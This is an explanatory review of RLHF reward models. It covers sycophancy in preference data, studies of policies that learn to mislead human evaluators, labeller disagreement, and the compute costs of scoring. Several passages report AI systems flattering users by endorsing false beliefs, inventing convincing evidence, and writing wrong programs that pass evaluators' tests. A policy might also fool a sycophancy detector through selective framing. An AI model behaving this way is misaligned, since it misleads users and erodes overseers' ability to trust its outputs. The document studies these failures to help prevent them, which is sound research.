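*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by confirming a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict the labellers' choices from these features. It was right on 71.3%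 of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response labellers chose. However, no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful responses.

The team then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had used another reward model to select each persuasive response from 4,096 samples, so the results show what can happen when responses are selected this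 heavily, not how often it happens in ordinary use.

Crowdworkers made the same kind of mistake, choosing the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They had not written the prompts, so they were not defending beliefs they had just expressed.

Agreeing with the user is often the right response, and later work distinguishes this from sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the user's claims and how far each response went along with them. The model's classifications matched people's on 92% of a 299-item sample. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the chosen response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

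| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF therefore comes from cases where the user's claim deserved agreement. Arena voters, by contrast, favoured agreement most strongly where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries and compared four responses at a time, shows little preference either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the collection method matters, since someone voting for a favourite chatbot may judge differently from someone asked to consider a range of values. The three datasets also contain different prompts and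 responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the collection method.

Even a weak preference among labellers can affect training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a reward model learns whether to score agreement or correction higher only from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the result depends on the average log odds that labellers prefer agreement across these pairs, rather than on how many pairs agreement wins. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth. Agreement wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average log odds are (9 × 0.2 − 2.94)/10 = −0.11, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

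Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous reply. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy overall while increasing it on particular questions. When Sharma and colleagues optimised against Claude 2's reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

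Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop optimisation from increasing agreement with a false belief. In the notation used here, it is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. Using the formula requires a program that can tell when the user is wrong and whether a response agrees. The policy may learn to fool that program too, for instance by endorsing a claim through selective framing.

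They also conjecture that people who label responses to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models, because these labellers may share the mistake in the prompt. Lambert raises the same question, but notes that it is hard to separate prompt writing from labelling in long conversations, where someone has to choose a response before the next message. Separating them would probably reduce the problem but not remove it, since Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had not written the prompts.

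### Mistakes that labellers cannot see

A labeller may want to choose the correct answer but lack the time or knowledge to recognise it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, along with the model's argument for it. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

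The researchers used PPO to train policies for each task. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated how the evaluators checked code. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

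| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgements | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The policies barely became more correct, but people's approval rate for their answers rose by 6 to 14 points. Evaluators tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. The trained policy argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

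*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in how the team had trained these policies. According to the review, the code cut the reading passages to under 500 tokens, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and was rewarded only for answers that sounded plausible.

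When the reviewers repeated the experiment with Arena votes, full passages and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again removed the text that had been missing from the original experiment, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its reward rose. The reviewers did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two policies, although they found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming prompts.

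The original human results still show that a policy can produce wrong answers that careful people accept more often, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. The faulty set-up resembles one in which labellers cannot check a response, so the risk is greatest where answers are long, technical and hard to verify.

Reward models add to the difficulty by scoring confident answers higher. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with a warning. A policy trained on such scores learns to leave out the expressions of doubt that might have prompted a labeller to check.

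### General labellers and experts

Hiring experts may not be enough to catch mistakes that general labellers can't see. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced programmers, but they misjudged 31% of programs even before the policy was optimised. They earned $9 for each correct verdict given with full confidence, about 18 times the $0.50 that Skywork suggested as a planning figure for a human label.

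The value of an expert depends on the kind of error that general labellers make. Suppose general labellers make random errors on 17% of pairs and experts on 5%. By the rule that a label is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, an expert's label is worth 0.81 and a general labeller's 0.44. The expert's label is worth about 1.9 times as much, so paying 18 times as much for it would be wasteful. But if most general labellers choose the wrong response, as with Mercury, collecting more of their labels cannot substitute for a label from someone who knows the answer.

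A developer can look for such pairs by having both experts and cheaper labellers label a small sample from each field. If the two groups' majority choices usually match in a field, the cheaper labels are good enough there. If they often differ, the developer should find out why before buying more labels, because experts can also share mistakes and preferences.

Little public evidence shows how much experts improve a reward model. HelpSteer3 includes specialist labels, but they don't settle the question. There seems to be no public study in which experts and general labellers judge the same scientific or medical pairs and a reward model is trained on each set of labels. Experts are also harder to book. Lambert says that developers must schedule work weeks in advance in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding.

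### One score for people who disagree

Labellers can also differ because they want different things. Suppose 70% of them belong to a group that prefers blunt advice to gentle advice by 2 points, and the other 30% prefer gentle advice by 2 points. The overall chance that a labeller chooses the blunt response is

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.65

A single reward model therefore scores the blunt response about 0.63 points higher, which matches neither group's preference. Best-of-N then always chooses the blunt response over the gentle one. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the blunt response by about 300,000. The minority almost never gets its preferred style, rather than getting it 30% of the time. The result would reverse if the developer had recruited mostly from the other group.

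A reward model can instead learn a separate score for each group, for example with a shared network and one output layer per group. A related approach predicts a range of scores for each response, so that disagreement produces a wide range rather than a middling score. Learning separate scores requires knowing which group each labeller belongs to, or having enough labels from each person to work it out. It also divides the data, so with 10,000 comparisons, the smaller group in this example has only 3,000 of its own.

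If the user's group is known, the policy can follow that group's score. If everyone must get the same response, the developer might choose the one whose lowest group score is highest. Suppose two groups score blunt advice 2 and 0, gentle advice 0 and 2, and a tactful but direct answer 1.2 and 1.2. With 70% of the weight on the first group, blunt advice has the highest weighted average, at 1.4, but the tactful answer has the highest minimum score. Choosing by lowest score works only if scores are comparable between groups, but each group's scores have their own arbitrary zero. The developer could subtract each group's average score for the starting policy's responses, though choosing that baseline is also a judgement about fairness.

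Following each user's preferences can also encourage sycophancy. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests of 14 language models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A gentle tone may suit some users better than others, but the correct answer to a factual question, such as which planet is hottest, doesn't depend on who asks.

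Some apparent differences in values come from unclear instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. If so, the developer should clarify the instructions before building a model for each group.

### Whether there is a preference to record

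Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some labels record no settled preference. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions changed so much over time that many seemed to have no stable opinion. The researchers call such answers *non-attitudes* and distinguish them from *constructed preferences*, which people form from whatever seems important when they are asked.

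In 44 cases, a PRISM rater gave very different scores to an identical exchange. Of these, 25 were classified as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 16.7% of ratings for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so a wider measure is more informative. Across pairs of nearly identical PRISM exchanges rated by the same person, 20% of scores differed by 15 points or more. These were also absolute ratings, so someone who scores more generously on one day than another will look inconsistent, even if they would choose the same response from a pair on both days.

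Agreement between labellers limits how common non-attitudes can be. Suppose a share s of labels are independent coin flips and labellers otherwise always agree. Two labellers then agree with probability

½ + ½(1 − s)²

The 72% agreement measured on summaries gives s = 34%. This is an upper estimate for that kind of coin flip, since some disagreements come from mistakes or differences in taste. If coin flips instead come from pairs that leave every labeller undecided, the fit to the voting results puts such pairs at about 19% of the total. Most labels in such data therefore carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

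However, high agreement does not prove that those preferences were settled. Two labellers with no view on a question may both pick the longer response because it looks more thorough, and the reward model will learn to favour length. The argument is therefore strongest for contested questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, where people have less to go on and may rely on the same superficial cues.

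Inconsistent labellers can also shift the average rating. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be automatic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that removing these annotators gives a better reward model. A cheaper first step is to show labellers a few pairs twice, some weeks apart and in the opposite order, and count how often their choice changes.

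### Instructions, reasons and AI assistance

Clearer instructions can make labellers pay less attention to superficial cues such as length. Zhang and colleagues compared two datasets that GPT-4 had labelled. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave a general preference, and the chosen responses were 36% longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, it judged helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the chosen responses were 13% longer. The two datasets also contained different responses, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap, and people may react to instructions differently from GPT-4. Clearer instructions also don't correct labellers' false beliefs, such as that Mercury is the hottest planet.

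Feedback helps labellers apply the instructions consistently. In Lambert's example of a six-week contract, the first weekly batches are partly for calibration, and the developer expects to throw out more of them than of the later ones. But feedback also passes on the beliefs of whoever gives it. A supervisor who thinks Mercury is the hottest planet will correct the labellers who chose Venus, and the labellers will then agree more often on the wrong answer.

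Written reasons can reveal a shared error that doesn't show in the labels. If most labellers write "closest to the Sun", a developer can see what went wrong. Reasons can also improve generative reward models, which may reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, since even a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' assessments with reasons that people had written for HelpSteer3. About 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed assessment, and the figure reached 44% for one small model.

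The Alibaba team therefore gave a generative reward model extra reward when its verdict was correct and its main arguments matched those given by humans. This improved both its verdicts and its assessments. In NVIDIA's earlier experiment, however, training a model to write an explanation first had made its verdicts slightly worse. Good reasons are expensive to collect, so the Alibaba team trained another model to predict the extra reward where no human reasons were available. This saves labour but can spread mistakes in the original reasons.

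AI assistance can supply knowledge that labellers lack, as it seems to have done for Skywork's annotators. But an assistant's explanation can persuade a labeller without being sound. In Wang and colleagues' test, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed assessment. Asking labellers for an initial choice before they see the assistant's view would at least show how often that view changes their minds.

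Some labellers may paste in a chatbot's verdict, which can make the data look better by raising agreement. Suppose two labellers normally agree 72% of the time, and each takes 30% of their verdicts from the same chatbot, which also agrees with people 72% of the time. Both use the chatbot on 9% of pairs, where the developer gets the same machine verdict twice instead of the two human opinions it paid for. The labellers always agree on those pairs, so their overall agreement rises to 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.72 = 75%.

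Written reasons offer less protection here, because the chatbot can write those too. Pairs with a known answer can help if the developer picks questions that people get right and common chatbots get wrong. Pairs that differ only in formatting can also help, because a labeller who relied on GPT-4 would show its strong preference for bold text. Neither test proves copying, because a person can make the same mistake or have the same taste.

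## What it costs to score with a large reward model

Labels are a one-off expense, but a developer pays for compute every time a reward model scores a response, and a single training run can require millions of scores. This cost matters most when the reward model is as large as the policy.

### Counting the operations

A network's parameters are mostly weights. For each token it reads, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. One forward pass over a text therefore takes about

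operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a network uses for each token. A *dense* network uses all its weights. A *mixture-of-experts* network divides many of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The name Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, indicates about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. This model needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token that a dense model of the same total size would need.

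The formula leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. In a standard dense design, attention increases the computation by a fraction of about T/(12d), where T is the number of tokens and d is the number of values in each token's representation. If d is 10,000, attention adds 3% for a text of 4,000 tokens but 83% for one of 100,000. The formula is accurate enough for chat answers but underestimates the computation for very long documents.

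Suppose a reward model has 100 billion active parameters, a prompt and response together have 4,000 tokens, and the policy writes 16,000 responses in each training step. One score takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 4,000 = 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so scoring the whole step takes

8 × 10¹⁴ × 16,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

An accelerator is a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, such as a GPU. One rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of NVIDIA's H100, would need 2 seconds per score and about 9 hours for the step if it achieved 40% of that rate in practice. A thousand of them would finish the step in 32 seconds. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, scoring costs about $27 a step, or $27,000 for a run of 1,000 steps. Each score costs about a sixth of a cent, so the $0.50 that Skywork suggested as a planning price for one human label would buy about 300 scores.

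### Finding room for the weights

The reward model's weights must also fit in memory. The memory they need depends on the total number of parameters, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes. The table shows the memory required at that size for several models, including two large language models whose parameter counts come from *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025).

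| Model | Total parameters | Weights at two bytes each | 80 GB accelerators needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small reward model | 6 billion | 12 GB | 1 |
| A medium-sized one | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.3 TB | 17 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 25 |

A reward model with a trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes of memory to store them, at 2 bytes per parameter, plus some working memory for the text it scores.

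Scoring with a reward model takes far less memory than training a policy of the same size. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, a system for running RLHF, point out that a reward model only has to keep its weights in memory, while a model in training also keeps its gradients and the optimiser's running records. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training*, estimate that training a model typically takes eight times as much memory as running it. On that estimate, a reward model as large as the policy adds about an eighth to the memory the policy needs.

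Developers must also decide where to run the reward model. Mainstream systems run generation, scoring and training on the same pool of GPUs, according to *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026). The models take turns because running several large ones at once can easily exhaust the memory. Developers can instead give the reward model its own accelerators, but these are idle while they wait for responses. Xiao and colleagues criticise an earlier system, trlX, for leaving the reward model's GPU idle like this. Developers can reduce this idle time by scoring finished responses while the policy is still generating longer ones.

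### Why OpenAI chose the smaller one

Larger reward models are worth considering despite these costs because they tend to rank held-out pairs more accurately and withstand more optimisation against them. They may also be necessary for hard material, since a reward model that can't follow a proof can score only how convincing it looks. Sheng and colleagues note that developers may pair a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model for such benefits.

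For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They found that a reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower held-out loss, but its training was less stable.

The instability mattered because PPO also needs a *value network*, which predicts the reward that a partly written response will eventually receive. PPO uses this prediction to measure whether a response was better or worse than expected. Ouyang and colleagues started their value network from the reward model, so an unstable reward model was a poor starting point.

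The other reason for using a smaller reward model was that a reward model and value network of 175 billion parameters would have greatly increased the compute PPO required. In preliminary experiments, reward models with 6 billion parameters trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies. These results are useful evidence that a lower held-out loss does not always lead to a better policy, but they come from early tests on prompts from 2022. A modern policy that writes long technical answers may need a more capable reward model.

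### A sixth of the arithmetic

Making the reward model as large as the policy sounds as if it would double the cost of training. It doesn't, because writing the responses is only one part of a training step. In the simplest loop with equal-sized models, the arithmetic for each parameter and token is:

| Stage | Operations per parameter per token |
|---|---|
| The policy writes the response | 2 |
| The starting policy reads it, for the KL penalty | 2 |
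| The reward model reads it | 2 |
| Training updates the policy | 6 |
| Total | 12 |

The update takes 6 operations because it includes a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes derivatives for both the weights and the values that pass between layers. Scoring therefore accounts for 2 of the 12 operations, or a sixth.

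PPO adds the value network. *ReaL* (2024), a paper on another RLHF system, breaks an iteration into six calls on four networks. Two of those calls are a forward pass of the value network, which adds 2 operations, and an update to it, which adds 6. This brings the total to 20 and reduces scoring's share to a tenth.

For models of different sizes, let P be the number of active parameters in the policy and R the number in the reward model. Without a value network, scoring's share of the arithmetic is

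2R / (10P + 2R) = R / (5P + R)

| Reward model's size relative to the policy | Scoring's share of the arithmetic |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 2% |
| Half | 9% |
| Equal | 17% |
| Three times | 38% |
| Ten times | 67% |

Scoring takes more than half of the total arithmetic only when the reward model is more than five times as large as the policy. An ensemble of five reward models, each the same size as the policy, would bring scoring to half. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scoring takes two-thirds. If the value network also has 70 billion parameters, the value network takes 73% and scoring falls to 18%.

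The same count suggests which part of OpenAI's 2022 decision saved the most compute. Ouyang and colleagues trained each policy on 256,000 responses and limited prompts and responses to about 1,000 tokens each. The table gives the most compute that each network could have used for the largest policy, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

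| Network | With 6 billion parameters | With 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| Value network | 0.28 | 8.3 |
| Policy, including the KL check | – | 10.4 |

Larger versions of the reward model and the value network would have roughly doubled the compute PPO needed, which is consistent with the team's statement that it would rise greatly. But four-fifths of the increase would have come from the value network. A 175-billion-parameter reward model alone would have added at most 2.1 petaflop/s-days to a run that took 60. For comparison, GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

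The total of 60 petaflop/s-days is much higher than the figures in the table because the team also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates, to stop the policy from losing other skills. They used eight pretraining examples for each response. If every example filled the 2,000-token context, the pretraining examples alone would account for about 50 petaflop/s-days.

Some newer algorithms, such as GRPO, have no value network. GRPO instead compares each response's score with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Removing the value network avoids most of the extra cost that OpenAI faced, as well as the risk that an unstable reward model will damage that network.

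### Why scoring takes less time than its share suggests

A reward model processes a whole response in one pass, while the policy generates it token by token, so scoring can take much less time than generation even when both require the same amount of arithmetic.

Scoring a long text keeps an accelerator's arithmetic units busy more easily than writing one does. To write each token, the accelerator must fetch every active weight from memory. An H100 can fetch about 1.6 trillion two-byte weights a second and perform 10¹⁵ operations in the same time, or about 600 per weight. Writing a single response uses only two of those 600, so the accelerator would have to write about 300 responses at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and it also has to store intermediate results for each unfinished response. A reward model that reads a 4,000-token text uses each fetched weight 4,000 times, so a single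 text is enough to keep those units busy.

Responses of unequal length make the waste worse. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million real conversations and found that the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. The short responses in a batch finish early and leave the hardware underused. In one of the paper's measurements, a copy of the policy that was still writing 24 responses produced 1,453 tokens a second, while another copy with only one response left produced 103. Moving five responses from the first copy to the second raised the combined rate from 1,556 tokens a second to 2,180.

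We can estimate the effect on a whole step by extending the hypothetical case above. We assume that the policy also has 100 billion active parameters and that there is no value network. We also assume that reading and updating use 40% of the accelerators' capacity, while writing uses 10%.

| Stage | Operations | Accelerator-hours | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 36 | 44% |
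| KL check | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | 11% |
| Scoring | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | 11% |
| Update | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 27 | 33% |

Scoring falls from 17% of the arithmetic to 11% of the time. If writing used only 5% of capacity, scoring would fall to 8%.

### Timings from training runs

Published timings agree with this, although few measure the reward model separately. Xiao and colleagues found that in DeepSpeed-Chat, a popular RLHF system of 2023, generation took more than 85% of a step and the update about 10%. All the reading passes, including scoring, took the remaining few per cent. Wang and colleagues (2025) put generation at more than 68%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives typical times for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs of 30 to 45 seconds for generation and 5 to 8 seconds for scoring, which is about a tenth of the 50 to 75 seconds for the whole step.

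*RELACE* (2026) measures a closely related task more precisely. A language model rereads finished attempts at a task to estimate which actions helped. Like scoring with a reward model, this is a forward pass over existing text, though no reward model is involved. The rereading averaged 6.85 seconds per step over 200 training steps, or 8% of the full 86-second step, compared with 49.16 seconds for generation and 9.03 for the update. By operation count, a forward pass should take a third as long as an update of an equal-sized model. Here it took three-quarters as long, so operation counts predict time only roughly.

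Replacing a reward model with a faster check saves scoring time but does not speed up generation, which can take up most of a training step. In the most expensive stage of training for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a pair of reasoning models, generation took 81% of the step time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for the larger one. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and accounted for most of the time. In an earlier stage, computing rewards with such a check took only about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps.

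Scoring will take a larger share of each step's time as engineers speed up generation. If the *RELACE* team halved their generation time and changed nothing else, the rereading pass would rise from 8% to 11% of the step. Engineers have already made improvements of this size. In another of Xiao and colleagues' set-ups, placing the models on different devices cut generation's share from 93% to 56%. In one *HybridFlow* example, generation and the policy update together took 59% of the total time, and everything else, including the value network, took the other 41%.

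### Padding and slow software

Poor software can make scoring much slower. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) timed two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, on a laptop with a 6 GB GPU.

Padding caused the biggest loss of speed. A GPU can process several responses as one batch, but they must all have the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. The GPU scored 39.8 responses a second when it handled them one at a time. In batches of eight, with every response padded to one fixed length, it scored 10.0 a second. Grouping responses of similar length before padding raised the rate to 53.7.

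Padding each batch only to its longest response should slow scoring less than padding to a fixed length. With two responses in a batch, it can at most double the number of tokens, whereas fixed-length padding cut the scoring rate by a factor of 3.6 even at that batch size. But one very long response can still add many tokens to a larger batch. If seven responses have 500 tokens and the eighth has 4,000, padding them all to 4,000 makes the reward model process 32,000 tokens instead of 7,500.

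The *runtime*, the software that executes the network's arithmetic, also affected scoring time. The table gives the median time to score one response.

| Runtime | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, default mode | 602 ms | 57 ms |
| PyTorch, compiled | 629 ms | 19 ms |
| ONNX Runtime, called from C++ | 336 ms | 27 ms |

The programming language hardly mattered. Calling ONNX Runtime from Python instead of C++ took 349 ms on the CPU. Running several copies of the reward model at once did not help either. On the GPU, two copies of the main model scored responses 19 times more slowly than one shared copy, and eight copies ran out of memory.

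These ratios may be very different for a reward model spread across dozens of data-centre accelerators. Faster scoring also saves little time overall when scoring is a small part of the training loop. If scoring takes 10% of a step, doubling its speed shortens the step by 5%. Sorting responses by length is still worth doing because it takes almost no time.

### When one response needs many scores

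Scoring takes a lot of compute when a method calls the reward model repeatedly for each response. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each sentence contributed to a response's score, so that training can reward the sentences that contributed more. It replaces each sentence in turn with several alternatives, scores each altered response, and records how much the score changes. A response with ten sentences and three alternatives for each would need 30 scores in addition to the original one.

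The team used a 9-billion-parameter policy and a 2-billion-parameter reward model on a single GPU. The formula above implies that one score per response would take about 4% of the arithmetic. But the extra scoring raised the time per step from 11.67 to 21.18 seconds, and 8.81 seconds of the increase came from testing the sentences. SCAR, an earlier method that estimates each token's contribution, took 26.98 seconds. ABC, which reuses attention weights from the reward model's ordinary pass, took 13.24 seconds.

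The extra computing had some benefit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the sentence method's policy won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, lost 36.5% and tied the rest. But the team gave every method the same number of training steps rather than the same amount of time. Ordinary RLHF could have run about 80% more steps in the time the sentence method took, and the comparison doesn't show whether those steps would have made up the difference.

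Long prompts can also multiply the compute needed for scoring. Suppose a policy generates 16 summaries of 200 tokens each for a 10,000-token document. It can process the document once and reuse the stored result, for a total of 13,200 tokens. A reward model that processes the document again with every summary handles 163,200 tokens, about 12 times as many. If the document comes first in its input, the reward model can do the same as the policy, which removes nearly all of the difference.

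### Best-of-N charges every request

Reinforcement learning needs the reward model only during training. A product that uses best-of-N needs it for every user request. Compared with writing a single answer, the arithmetic rises by a factor of about

N × (1 + R/P)

With 16 samples and a reward model as large as the policy, each request takes 32 times the computation of an ordinary answer. With a reward model one-tenth as large, it takes 17.6 times. A smaller reward model can therefore save almost half of this computation, but the policy still has to generate all 16 answers.

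Scoring answers for a live service soon takes more computing than training. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, each answer and its prompt together total 1,000 tokens, and a reward model with 100 billion active parameters scores 16 answers per request. Scoring then takes 3.2 × 10²² operations a day, which requires about 930 accelerators running around the clock at 40% of their capacity. Ten hours of scoring would use as much computing as all 1,000 steps of the hypothetical training run.

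Users also have to wait longer. The policy can generate the 16 answers in parallel, but the system can't choose one until the longest is finished and the reward model has scored them all. Chatbots usually show the first words of an answer while the policy generates the rest, but the product can't do that here because it doesn't yet know which answer to show.

The return on extra samples falls quickly. If quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model makes no errors, going from 10 answers to 100 raises the expected quality of the best answer by only about one standard deviation. With a real reward model, the gain would be smaller. Best-of-N is therefore easiest to justify when a better answer is very valuable and there are few requests. For a mass-market product, it is usually cheaper to select the best answers once and train the policy on them.

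A small reward model may be enough for reranking in a narrow field. *Med-REFL* (2025), a project on medical reasoning, trained reward models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the values of individual reasoning steps, not on human comparisons. These models helped when used to choose among several answers at inference. When used to select training data, they did not beat the project's existing method, which had already calculated the value of each step.

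### What developers disclose

Developers of leading models used to publish the sizes of their reward models, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and Anthropic did for its chat experiments in 2022. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy model scores its own outputs, so the reward model is the same size as the policy.

Academic and open projects still tend to name their scoring model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to judge policies with between 4 and about 30 billion parameters. The judge has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smallest policy, so it needs far more memory. But only about 3 billion of its parameters are active for each token, so it needs less computation per token than that policy.

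The companies behind the leading closed models do not appear to have published comparable figures for their current systems, so outsiders can't tell whether they use reward models as large as their policies, or how much of their training budget goes on scoring. The hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters shows how the costs scale, but it is not an estimate of what any company spends.

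## Reward models that reason, and cheaper ways to score

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict, so it has to generate text one token at a time, the same slow process that makes a policy expensive to run.

### What a generative reward model writes

The judging prompt in *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is typical, though the details vary. It contains a question, two responses and five criteria to apply in order: safety, accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness and helpfulness. A response that fails any of the first three loses immediately. The model gives an initial choice, compares the responses on the criteria, and then gives its final verdict.

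Other generative reward models pick their own criteria. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works in two turns. In the first, it selects a few of nine possible criteria and lists possible faults in each response. For a question about a drug dose, it might select factual accuracy and safety, and flag that the dose in one response looks too high. In the second turn, it checks the responses for those faults and picks the better one. Removing the second turn lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points, but adding a third and a fourth also made the verdicts worse. The researchers suspect that with the extra turns the model starts to find faults that aren't there.

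Both of these models are *pairwise*, meaning they compare two responses. A *pointwise* model gives a single response a score, such as 7 out of 10. A language model samples its words at random, so its assessments vary between runs. With either kind, the developer can run the model several times and average the scores or take a majority vote of the verdicts.

These models are still trained on human comparisons. The model writes an assessment of each labelled pair, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its verdict matches the human label. Jiao and colleagues also tried rewarding it for predicting how strong the preference was, but a right-or-wrong reward worked better. This reward also goes to correct verdicts with flawed assessments, which Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found to be common. They found that the same mismatch was very rare in mathematics problems, because a correct answer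 is much harder to guess than a choice between A and B.

### How the cost multiplies

Suppose a prompt and response together have 4,000 tokens. A scalar model processes only those 4,000 tokens. A generative model of the same size that writes eight assessments of 1,000 tokens each also has to generate 8,000 tokens. If it reads the input once and reuses the stored result, it processes 12,000 tokens in total, which takes three times the computation of the scalar model. If the software reads the input again for every assessment, the total is 40,000 tokens, which takes ten times the computation.

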